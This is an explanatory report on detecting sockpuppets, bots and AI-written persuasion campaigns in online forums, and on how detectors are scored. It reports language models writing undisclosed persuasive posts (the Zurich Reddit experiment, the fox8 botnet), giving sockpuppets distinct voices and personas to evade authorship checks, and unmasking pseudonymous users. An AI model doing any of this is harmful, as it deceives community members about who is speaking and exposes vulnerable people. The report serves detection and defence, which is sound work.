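# Detecting AI-driven persuasion campaigns in online communities before they shape training data

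## Fake participation in online communities and how its detection is measured

Fake participation in an online community means posting, replying or voting while misleading other members about who is taking part. Forms that predate modern AI include sockpuppeting, where one person runs several accounts that appear to belong to unrelated people; astroturfing, where a company or government organises support that is made to look like the spontaneous view of ordinary people; and social bots, which are accounts run by software. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write the messages in all of these cases and can also run accounts with little human direction. An AI-driven persuasion campaign is an organised, undisclosed effort to change opinions in which language models write the messages or run the accounts. Researchers and platforms have built many detectors for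 fake participants, but a detector's measured performance depends heavily on what it is meant to find and how its results are checked.

Suppose a member of a city's online forum asks whether the council should charge for street parking, and twenty replies support the charge. Fifteen residents wrote one reply each, and the other five replies came from one operator hired by a parking company. The operator had a language model write each reply in a different voice, then posted them by hand from five accounts. A reader would count twenty supporters, though only sixteen people were involved. Nobody notices, and a year later a developer copies the forum into a training set for a new language model. The copy includes the text and vote counts but no record of who ran each account.

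Most of this has already happened on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of topic forums. Over several months, researchers from the University of Zurich used multiple accounts to post AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a forum with 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025) where people ask for arguments against views they hold. The forum's moderators found out because the researchers told them (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

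### Six properties that often get run together

People who call the five parking replies "fake" might mean any of six things:

- Common control: one person or organisation decides what several accounts do.
- Hidden sponsorship: someone with a stake in the outcome pays for or directs the posts, and readers can't see it.
- Automation: software operates the account.
- Coordination: the accounts act on a shared plan, so their behaviour is not independent.
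- Machine authorship: a language model wrote the words.
- Deceptive intent: the aim is to make readers believe something false about who is speaking, why, or how many of them there are.

The field's vocabulary has not helped to keep these separate. In 2018 Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for groups "working together to mislead others on who they are". The term combines coordination and deception, and most academic studies adopted its definition. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, separates coordination from authenticity, harm, and the degree of central planning. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies cases by whether the content, the actors or the process is distorted, and then by whether anyone disclosed it. Neither scheme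 treats machine authorship as a separate dimension. That made sense when accounts that posted machine-written text were nearly always automated, but the parking operator does not fit that pattern.

Disclosed bots are automated, and a machine may also write their posts, but they don't deceive anyone. In 2026, Reddit began putting an [App] label on accounts that use automation in permitted ways so that users know they are dealing with a machine, Social Media Today reported. A bot detector that flags such an account has correctly identified automation, but the flag is not evidence of a campaign. Malkamäki and colleagues similarly rate strategic misrepresentation as unlikely for bots that amplify sound public-health information, even when many of them act together.

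Members of a genuine activist group might all paste the same script into a forum on the same evening. This is strong coordination, but the other elements are absent because each account belongs to a separate person who believes the script. Platforms have struggled with cases like this. In June 2020, many teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they had no plan to attend, which inflated the expected turnout. As Mannocci and colleagues recount, Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and were not trying to mislead Facebook users. But they were certainly trying to mislead the rally's organisers, so whether they had deceptive intent depends on whom one counts as the audience.

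Accounts can also look coordinated when they aren't, because people react to the same news, keep similar hours, or post a lot. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, argue that a group of similar accounts is evidence of coordination only if such ordinary patterns cannot explain the similarity. They point out that common clustering methods will find groups in any network, including a random one.

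Researchers also disagree about whether anonymity is inauthentic. Mannocci and colleagues class Arab Spring protesters who hid their names from the authorities as inauthentic but harmless. Malkamäki and colleagues would count a hidden identity as misrepresentation only if the person pretends to be someone they are not. The second rule suits online forums better because nearly everyone there uses a pseudonym, so a test for concealed names would flag nearly all members.

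A post that a non-native speaker drafts and a language model tidies for grammar is partly machine-written, but that alone does not make it fake participation. Reddit's policies allow people to write posts with AI, although the moderators of each forum may set stricter rules, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) describes how detectors struggle to tell lightly polished human writing from text that a model generated outright. Detectors can also misclassify non-native writing that involved no AI. In a 2023 test of seven detectors, summarised in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), one detector flagged nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students as machine-written. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026),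 in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 newer detectors on non-native academic manuscripts and on versions corrected by professional editors. The share of human-written texts wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector, and the same human edits raised the AI score in some detectors and lowered it in others. The problem is probably worse for forum posts because they are short. The detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

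A paid human commenter has one account, writes her own sentences, posts at human hours, and never mentions the company that pays her. She hides her sponsorship and intends to deceive, but there is no second account to compare with hers and no machine-generated text to find. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) similarly describes the behaviour of an ill-intentioned user with a single fake account as inauthentic but uncoordinated. Evidence against the commenter would have to come from outside the forum, from a contract or a payment.

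| Case | Common control | Hidden sponsorship | Automation | Coordination | Machine authorship | Deceptive intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking operator with five accounts | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Disclosed bot | no | no | yes | no | perhaps | no |
| Activists with a shared script | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Non-native speaker polishing posts | no | no | no | no | partly | no |
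| Paid human commenter | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |

Most people object to the deceptive intent behind fake participation, but no detector measures intent. Software can compare writing styles, posting times and shared links, and investigators infer from these what the operator wanted. Malkamäki and colleagues therefore recommend gathering several kinds of evidence before calling anything a campaign, and they give the most weight to coordination combined with a lack of disclosure. This approach is sensible for large operations, but it mostly misses the lone paid commenter.

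### Where the right answers come from

Testing a detector requires knowing which accounts or messages are fake. This knowledge, called ground truth, is scarce for online campaigns. Researchers usually get it from human labels, platform takedowns, or campaigns they plant themselves.

Human labelling means that people mark accounts or posts as fake or organic (not part of a campaign). It works for crude fakes, but the labels reflect what the labellers think a fake looks like, and a detector trained on them learns the same assumptions. If labellers associate stiff or unusually formal prose with machines, they will mark people who write that way as fake in the data used to judge detectors. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal evidence that human readers, as well as detectors, mistake autistic writing styles for AI. Malkamäki and colleagues also note that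 annotated accounts may represent real behaviour poorly, and that platforms and their users keep changing after the labelling is done.

Takedowns are the accounts that a platform has removed or suspended for manipulation. Platforms can see login records and network addresses that outsiders can't, so a takedown often rests on better evidence than a human label does. However, *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) describes takedown lists as incomplete and biased towards whatever platforms already detect. The lists also depend on each platform's policy. Google and Twitter took down accounts belonging to Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda effort against the Hong Kong democracy movement, but Reddit found the same campaign's content poor and one-sided and declined to treat it as a breach of its rules. A researcher who relied on Reddit's removals would have labelled those accounts genuine.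 Telegram, the messaging service that *TeleTwin* studies, publishes no takedown data.

An incomplete list of fake accounts can make a good detector look bad. Suppose a campaign runs 30 accounts, and the platform finds and bans 20 of them. A perfect detector would flag all 30 and nothing else, but scored against the bans, 10 of its flags would count as mistakes and only 67% as correct. A second detector that reproduced the platform's decisions would score 100%, despite missing 10 of the campaign's accounts.

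Researchers avoid this problem by planting a campaign whose members they know. They can insert the fake messages into a stored copy of real discussion, where the public never sees them, or release the campaign in a simulated community. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did both. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran, added campaigns written by a language model, and then repeated the exercise in a simulation of the same channels. Every detector failed in the simulation because the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so a campaign of similar messages no longer stood out. Real discussion avoids that problem, but it may contain real campaigns that nobody has found, and a detector that flags one is scored as making an error. In both settings, the planted campaign is only as realistic as the researchers'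 idea of how an operator behaves. The Zurich accounts avoided some of these problems by arguing with real people on a live forum, but few would defend that method, and Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical".

The genuine accounts in the labeled data need as much care as the fake ones. Iannucci and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pantè and others that re-examined earlier reports of coordination between different states' information operations. The statistical evidence for coordination disappeared once the study added genuine accounts for comparison.

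### The measures, and what a low base rate does to them

Most detectors score each account or message and flag those above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine cases. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine cases wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake case above a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

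Once the threshold is fixed, other measures matter more. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine cases that the detector wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fake. The base rate is the share of all cases that are fake. Because precision and the false-positive rate have different denominators, a detector with a low false-positive rate can still have low precision when fakes are rare.

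If 500 of a forum's 100,000 accounts belong to a campaign, the base rate is 0.5%. A detector that catches 90% of the campaign accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the 99,500 genuine ones would flag 450 campaign accounts and 1,990 genuine ones. Its precision would be 450 divided by 2,440, or about 18%, so more than four in five flagged accounts would belong to ordinary members.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of fakes caught and *f* the false-positive rate, then

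precision = *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The same detector gives very different results as *b* changes:

| Base rate | Fakes among 100,000 accounts | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 25% | 25,000 | 22,500 | 1,500 | 94% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 45 | 1,999 | 2% |

The top row shows the result for a test set with equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts. The 25% row matches the parking thread, where five of the twenty replies were fake, so a moderator who already suspects that thread can put some trust in a flag, but someone scanning the whole forum can't. ROC-AUC doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on the base rate. A detector that gave only this yes-or-no answer would have a ROC-AUC of 0.94 in every row.

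Real base rates are hard to measure because nobody has the ground truth. Malkamäki and colleagues report two estimates of the share of Twitter accounts with AI-generated profile pictures, one visible sign of fakery. The first is between 0.021% and 0.044%, and the second, based on nearly 15 million pictures, is 0.052%. The true share of fake accounts must be higher, since many use stolen photographs or no picture, but these figures make the bottom row of the table seem more plausible.

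Whether 18% precision is acceptable depends on how the flags are used. They are quite useful as leads for a human investigator, because nearly one in five flagged accounts belongs to the campaign, compared with one in 200 across the forum. But automatically banning every flagged account would expel 1,990 genuine members to remove 450 fakes. To reach 90% precision in this forum while catching the same 450, the detector could wrongly flag only 50 accounts, a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. Verifying that rate would take many thousands of accounts known to be genuine, because only about one error is expected per 2,000. An average rate can also hide differences between groups. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that the false positives of a detector based on similarity of meaning fell unevenly across political perspectives.

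Fake accounts that go undetected also do harm, some of it after a discussion has ended. Developers train language models on forum text, treat votes as a sign of which answers people prefer, and use both to test what a model has learned about human opinion. Chatbots also look up discussions while answering, and company executives and outside studies put Reddit among the sources they cite most often, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a biohacking forum describe peptide and hormone companies that covertly post there so that chatbots will pick up the posts. Reddit also removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026).

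## Sockpuppets, or several accounts run by one person

The parking operator's five accounts are sockpuppets because one person controls them all and each poses as independent of the others. A second account is usually harmless without that pretense. People keep one for a hobby, or for a subject they don't want to discuss under a name their colleagues know. Some need one for safety. Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, mention editors of politically contentious articles, since people have gone to prison for editing Wikipedia. The paper also treats ban evasion as a separate problem. A banned member who returns under a new name has only one working account, so they don't appear to be several people.

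Evidence that two accounts share an operator comes from technical records or from what the accounts do in public. Only the platform holds the technical records, which include network addresses, device details and login times. These can link accounts that have never discussed the same subject, though a shared address can also link strangers who work in the same office. Anyone can collect the public evidence, such as similar writing, appearances in the same threads, and replies that support each other. Readers can usually see only vote totals, while the platform can also see who cast each vote.

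### Sockpuppets before language models

The most detailed study of ordinary sockpuppetry, *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017), predates language models that could write a passable forum post. It examined the comment sections of nine websites, including CNN, Breitbart, Major League Baseball and a Korean pop music site. Disqus, which hosted the comments, supplied 62.7 million posts along with anonymised network addresses.

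Nobody had labelled the sockpuppets, so the researchers derived labels from these records. They first dropped the 5% of addresses with the most users and the 5% of accounts with the most addresses, because a shared proxy can make strangers look like one person. They then linked two accounts if both had posted in the same discussion from the same address within 15 minutes of each other, in at least three discussions. This rule identified 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, most with just two accounts. It surely missed operators who changed address or waited an hour between posts, and it may have wrongly linked a few couples who shared an internet connection.

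The rule also doesn't test for pretence, since Kumar and colleagues counted any account whose owner had another one. They used display names to find the deceivers. In 947 groups the names differed substantially, and they called these accounts pretenders. In 403 groups the names were nearly identical, so other members could guess who was behind them. Operators took less care to vary their email addresses, which only the platform could see and which resembled each other more closely than the display names did.

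Individual sockpuppets were hard to tell from ordinary users with similar activity. They used "I" slightly more often and started fewer discussions, and moderators deleted 11% of their posts, compared with 8% for the comparison group. Pairs stood out far more. Two accounts run by the same person appeared together in 6.6 comment threads on average, compared with 0.3 for random pairs of ordinary users, and voted on each other's posts 9.4 times, compared with 0.4. About 30% of sockpuppets supported their partner in arguments. Another 10% argued against their partner, sometimes so weakly that the aim may have been to discredit the opposing view.

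A classifier that had to decide whether a single account was a sockpuppet reached a ROC-AUC of only 0.68. It reached 0.91 when it had to pick a known sockpuppet's partner from two other accounts. The second score is probably inflated. The labelling rule required partners to post in the same discussions at nearly the same time, and one of the classifier's inputs was the number of threads the two accounts shared, so it was partly recovering the rule that produced its labels.

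Searching a whole forum for pairs also makes the base-rate problem much worse. A forum with 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs, and the parking operator's five accounts make up 10 of them. A matcher that wrongly linked one pair in a million would produce about 5,000 false links. The 20 accounts in the parking thread form only 190 pairs, including all 10 real ones. Pair matching is therefore much more useful to a moderator who suspects a particular thread than to one searching the whole site.

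### How Wikipedia investigates

*Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (Solorio, Hasan and Mizan, 2013) describes how Wikipedia investigated suspected sockpuppets at the time. Any editor could open a case but had to supply evidence of suspicious behaviour, such as the timing of edits, the choice of articles or the way the accounts voted in disagreements. An administrator weighed this evidence and could then ask for help from a "checkuser", one of a restricted group of editors with access to network addresses. Checkusers stepped in only after others had gathered strong behavioural evidence. Raszewski and De Kock (2025) describe a process that is still manual, with technical logs as a supplement.

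Investigations by editors are slow, but they can uncover large operations. In 2015, a two-month investigation by Wikipedia's editors ended with administrators blocking 381 accounts, in a case they called Orangemoody after the first account they found. The operators looked for businesses whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected, then demanded money to publish and protect the articles. Some posed as administrators. Wikipedia deleted more than 200 articles that the accounts had created. Investigators suspected a group rather than a single operator, but the accounts were still under common direction and posing as unrelated volunteers.

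### Identifying a writer from habits

In one case that Solorio and colleagues reproduce, an editor called Inanna and a supposedly unrelated editor called Altau both left out the space after a full stop. Stylometry, the identification of authors from their writing habits, makes this kind of observation systematic:

1. The analyst collects text from each account, ideally on several subjects, so that a shared topic doesn't pass for a shared author.
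2. Software turns each text into a list of numbers. Older systems counted features that people had chosen, such as punctuation marks, sentence lengths and common words like "the" and "of". Newer ones use a neural network trained to give similar numbers to texts by the same author.
3. The software measures how far apart two lists are. A common measure is cosine distance, 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), where *u* and *v* are the two lists. It is 0 when they point in the same direction.
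4. The analyst runs the same measurement on pairs of texts whose authors are known and picks the threshold that best separates same-author from different-author pairs.
5. Two suspect accounts whose distance falls below the threshold count as a likely match.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) followed these steps with Amazon reviews and a neural network called LUAR. The average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between reviews by different people. The best threshold was 0.26, and the ROC-AUC was 0.96. But the reviews were about 700 words long, and the reviewers presumably had no reason to disguise themselves.

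Results on real sockpuppets have been much weaker. Solorio and colleagues used hand-chosen features to compare two editors' discussion-page comments in each of 623 cases. Wikipedia had confirmed 305 of these as sockpuppets and rejected 105, and the researchers built the rest by pairing editors whom nobody had accused. Their classifier scored 73% on the F-measure, which combines precision with the share of sockpuppets caught. A program that called every pair a match would score about 66%, if the measure was calculated only for the confirmed cases, as is usual. *Detecting Sockpuppets in Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2017) reports lower scores on the confirmed cases when the writers being tested were absent from the training data.

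These hand-built classifiers are now mainly of historical interest. Raszewski and De Kock trained a neural network on about 12,000 past Wikipedia investigations so that it could adapt quickly to a new operator. For each new case, it received edits by one sockpuppet and had to pick out edits by the operator's other accounts. Its precision was 69%, and its ROC-AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the same design without the earlier cases. Sockpuppets wrote about a third of the edits in this test. If they wrote one edit in 200, precision would fall to roughly 2% at the same error rates. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the system cannot replace human investigators, and they did not test it on AI-written edits.

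### When a model gives each account its own voice

All of these methods assume that an operator keeps the same habits across accounts. This was reasonable in 2017, when Kumar and colleagues found that sockpuppets with the same operator wrote more like each other than like ordinary users. The assumption fails if the operator doesn't do the writing. In *The Assistant Erased You* (2026), heavy rewriting by a language model removed more than three quarters of the authorship signal that LUAR could recover from blogs and company emails. Most of the signal disappeared even when the model was told to preserve the author's voice. Light grammar correction removed far less.

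Language models have writing habits of their own, though. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers that were about 87% accurate at telling human reviews from those of six models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This helps determine whether a machine wrote a post, but is much less useful for determining who controls an account. Five accounts that all sound like Claude might belong to one operator, or to five people who each use Claude. The second explanation is quite plausible, since Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31% of the text in a filtered sample of the web from August 2026 was AI-generated.

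An operator might also ask the model to write in five different voices. The closest evidence comes from attempts to imitate specific people, which is a harder task. Gupta and Ishihara gave each of the six models three reviews by one person and asked for a new review in the same style. Five of the models passed as the author 0–3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. Its 400 reviews contained more than 1,400 sentences taken word for word from the examples. The earlier studies they review have conflicting results, and in one, more strategic attacks got past authorship checks up to 78% of the time.

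These results should not reassure moderators much. The parking operator needs five accounts that sound different from each other, but they don't have to sound like anyone in particular. Gupta and Ishihara didn't test this, but in their plots the reviews by the GPT, Claude and Gemini models varied in style about as widely as the human ones. Their models also date from January 2026 or earlier. When Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, it could imitate some users well enough to mistake its imitations for their writing. For 45% of the 166 users whose real comments it recognised and whom it rated as familiar, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the user. Human readers might be easier or harder to fool.

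*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites security researchers who could find only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is an average of nearly 90 agents per person. The agents' writing gives little hint that so few people run them. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), the topics that agents discussed overlapped with those of their creators by just 1.9%.

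Attempts to count how many Moltbook agents share an operator, using public signals, have produced very different results. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found at least one sign of shared control, such as duplicate posts or numbered variants of the same name, in 13.7% of 27,270 agents. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) put the figure at 66.1% of 174,458. The signal that contributed most to the higher figure was a burst of posts less than a second apart, which is good evidence that the posting is automated but poor evidence that one operator is behind it. Running many agents on Moltbook also isn't necessarily deceptive, because the site doesn't present each agent as a separate person.

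For moderators, a difference in writing style is now weak evidence that accounts belong to different people. A match can still expose an operator who writes the posts personally. Technical records remain useful even when a model writes the posts. If the parking operator posts from one computer, the five accounts may share an IP address and a device, however different they sound. The forum's members can't see those records. They can only notice that the same five accounts keep defending parking charges. Methods for finding groups of similar accounts look for this kind of pattern.

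### Linking accounts by what people reveal

Language models also give investigators a new way to link accounts, based more on what people say than on how they say it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise the revealing details in each account's posts, such as interests, places and jobs. Software then searched for accounts with similar summaries, and a model compared the best candidates and picked the most likely match. The system ranked its matches by confidence so that the researchers could discard the doubtful ones.

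To test their system on accounts known to belong to the same person, Lermen and colleagues split the histories of real Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and treated the parts as separate accounts. The system had to match 5,000 earlier parts against 10,000 candidates. It correctly linked about a third of the users at 99% precision, whereas an older method that compared which forums people posted in found almost nobody even at 90% precision. They calculated that a simpler version of the system would still find at least 9% of true matches at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match.

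Accounts are much easier to link when the person behind them reveals more. In another test, the researchers separated users' comments in Reddit's main film forum from their comments in smaller film forums. At 90% precision, the system linked 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The most recent models can sometimes identify a comment's author without searching. Desai and colleagues showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 one new Reddit comment at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates, and it named the correct account for 31% of the comments. The success rate was 69% for users with more than 500 posts in the forum over the previous year and 2% for users with none. The model presumably recognises people whose writing was in its training data. Rewriting the comments with AI was only a partial defence because the rewritten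 comments kept their content. It reduced Opus 5.5's success rate from 17% to 10%.

A moderator could use such a model to connect a suspicious new account to a prolific older one. But neither study tested operators who invent their personas, and results would probably be worse for them. The people whose Reddit histories were split had described the same real life in both halves. A language model can give each sockpuppet a different job, home town and taste in films, leaving no shared biography to find. A new account also has no history for a model to have learned. The models Desai and colleagues tested named the reviewer only 1–4% of the time on peer reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-written.

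So these tools are likely to work best on people who post honestly under a pseudonym, and worst on the operators moderators most want to catch. Lermen and colleagues list activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers among those at risk. Raszewski and De Kock warn that even their much weaker system could expose harmless second accounts. Members can do little to protect themselves after posting, because deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models already trained on them.

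In 2013, Solorio and colleagues argued that automated style analysis would protect privacy, because administrators could catch sockpuppets without looking at anyone's network address. That argument is much harder to make now, because anyone who can copy a forum's public posts can try to link its members, whereas a checkuser's search is restricted to a few trusted people and requires prior evidence. Lermen and colleagues, whose web-searching version cost only $1 to $4 per profile, suggest that platforms limit automated access and bulk downloads of user data. These limits would protect pseudonymous members but also make it harder for outside researchers to look for campaigns.

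## Bots, or accounts run by software

The parking operator posted by hand. If software had done the posting, the five accounts would also have been social bots. Matching sockpuppets takes at least two accounts, but a program can leave traces in a single account's record, such as posting far more often than people do or following many accounts that don't follow back. So researchers have mostly looked for bots one account at a time. Most of the research used Twitter, now X, because the company used to let researchers download account data for free.

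### How Botometer scores an account

The best-known detector is Botometer, a free service that Indiana University launched in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. It is a supervised detector, which means that it learns from accounts that someone has already labelled as bot or human. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, and several earlier studies describe how it works:

1. Researchers collect labelled accounts. BotOrNot learned from about 15,000 bots and 15,000 humans.
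2. Software turns each account into more than 1,000 features, or measurements. They cover its profile, its friends, its wider network, the timing of its posts, and the language and emotional tone of what it posts.
3. A classifier learns which features separate the bots from the humans. A common choice is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the account has fewer than 50 followers.
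4. The classifier gives any new account a score between 0 and 1. Higher scores mean that the account looks more like the labelled bots.
5. Whoever is using the score picks a threshold and treats accounts above it as bots.

*Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes 0.5 as the most common threshold and cites a ROC-AUC of 0.99 for Botometer's fourth version. Given such scores, many social scientists used Botometer to count bots or remove them from their data before studying elections or the spread of false news.

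Botometer depended on live data from Twitter, which restricted access in 2023. Elmas finds that the public ran about 520 checks a day in June 2023 and none by early July. The service returned in September 2024, but it provides only past scores, so it can't assess new accounts. Researchers also find it much harder to collect new examples of bots, and many still test their detectors on accounts from a decade ago.

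The service's logs also show which accounts people suspected while they could still check. The typical checked account was about twice as old as the typical active account, and more likely to post about politics or cryptocurrency. A name ending in a long string of digits, which many people take as the mark of a bot, made almost no difference to whether an account was checked. Some of this suspicion was well placed. By August 2026, X had suspended 22.3% of the accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. X may have suspended them for something other than automation, however.

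### Why high test scores misled

*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes almost 1,000 automated accounts that a marketing firm ran for one candidate in the 2014 race for mayor of Rome. The accounts had stolen photographs, invented biographies and thousands of followers. They posted a few harmless tweets a day, mostly quotations and songs, but whenever the candidate tweeted, all of them retweeted the message within minutes.

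BotOrNot detected only 21% of these accounts, though it detected 95% of another group that advertised products on Amazon. Cresci and colleagues hired 247 people who had shown they could recognise ordinary spam accounts. These labellers identified 91% of the older, cruder bots but only 24% of the newer ones. Years after most of the accounts in the three newer groups had opened, Twitter had suspended fewer than 5% of each group.

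The Rome accounts stood out only when someone compared them with each other. For their own detection method, the researchers wrote each account's actions as a string of letters and looked for long sequences that many accounts shared. The method caught 97% of the bots, and 98% of the accounts it flagged were bots. However, the researchers had also labelled the bots by looking for behaviour that accounts had in common, which gave their method an advantage in this test. Kumar and colleagues' sockpuppet matcher benefited from its labels in a similar way.

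Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer's third version on accounts that should have been easy to classify. They collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months, including members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and self-declared bots. The ROC-AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.94 in a paper by Botometer's creators. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then adjusted the sample so that 15% of accounts were bots, an estimate for Twitter as a whole, and applied a threshold of 0.76 from earlier research. Botometer missed about 80% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it flagged belonged to humans. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 2.5%. At the same error rates, in a forum where 0.5% of accounts were bots, only about 4% of flagged accounts would be bots.

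The results were worse for German accounts. When German politicians served as the human examples, 76% of flagged accounts were human. Most of the politicians whom Botometer mistook for bots had not been tweeting much. An earlier study that used the same threshold concluded that 9.9% of the followers of German parties were social bots, but many of those followers may have been real people who rarely post. Over the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others, so a researcher's count depended partly on the date. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that Botometer's fourth version performs better overall but expect several of these problems to remain.

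A detector can do well in one test and badly in the next because of how researchers put the datasets together. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, replaced complex detectors with single decision trees that asked at most four questions in a row. On most datasets these came close to the best published results. Three of the rules make the reason fairly obvious:

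| Dataset | Simple rule | Accuracy of the rule | Best published accuracy | Why the rule works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | Has the account tweeted the word "earthquake"? | 98% | about 100% | The human accounts came from a project that contacted people who tweeted about earthquakes |
| TwiBot-20 | Is the account verified? | 82% | 87% | Collection started from well-known verified users, and every verified account counted as human |
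| caverlee-2011 | Mainly, when did the account open? | 91% | 99% | Researchers lured active spam accounts over about eight months, and few of those were old |

These rules have little to do with how bots behave. A detector with 1,000 features can learn them without anyone noticing, because its decisions are much harder to inspect than a single question. BotOrNot was originally trained on accounts from the same collection as caverlee-2011, not on cresci-2017, so the earthquake problem doesn't explain why it missed the Rome bots in cresci-2017. The problem does cast doubt on later detectors that trained on cresci-2017 and reported near-perfect scores.

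Hays and colleagues also trained a random forest on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots caught and the share of humans cleared, so guessing scores 50%. The detector scored between 52% and 62% in seven of ten tests. It scored 77–84% in the other three, but those test datasets shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. Adding more datasets of the same kind is therefore unlikely to produce a detector that works on new accounts.

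Researchers still rely on these datasets. La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, trained detectors on all three datasets in the table. They also used older open language models to classify accounts directly, with a few examples but no training. This approach was right about 67% of the time on TwiBot-20, compared with the 82% that Hays and colleagues got by checking for a verified badge. Part of the gap probably comes from the dataset, because a model not trained on TwiBot-20 has had little chance to learn its quirks.

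### Bots that write with a language model

One of the first well-documented botnets (groups of bots under common control) to use a language model was discovered because its operator mistakenly let the bots post ChatGPT's refusals. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase that ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. They found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and April 2023. Most of the accounts were probably not bots, since 76% of a sample of 100 that they checked by hand seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the others in the sample kept linking to the same three suspicious news sites, and 1,140 of all the accounts found had linked to at least one of them. The researchers named this group fox8 after one of the sites.

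The fox8 accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They posted selfies copied from other people's pages and mixed original tweets with replies and retweets, as a person might. About 81% of the leaked messages were refusals to write harmful or hateful content, so the operator had evidently requested some. Such requests may still have been a minority, because harmless requests rarely trigger a refusal and so rarely appear among the leaked messages.

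This search could find only operators who published a model's output without checking it. It would miss a more careful operator, or one whose model did not refuse. So fox8 is good evidence that such botnets exist, but it doesn't show how common they are or what a well-run one looks like. Yang and Menczer thought there were probably many more like it.

Botometer caught almost none of the fox8 accounts. Its training data predated ChatGPT, and each account looked fairly normal on its own. Two detectors of machine-written text also failed to identify the accounts reliably. The clearest sign was that the accounts followed, retweeted and replied to each other unusually often, which is evidence of coordination rather than automation.

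Careful operators are hard to find, so Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) built their own botnet in *BotSim*. They copied a year of discussion from six Reddit news forums, including the posts and comments of 1,907 real users, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, run 1,000 accounts inside the copy. Each bot had an invented persona, read the discussion, and chose what to post and whom to answer. Its task was to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict or US politics, and to hide it among comments on other news.

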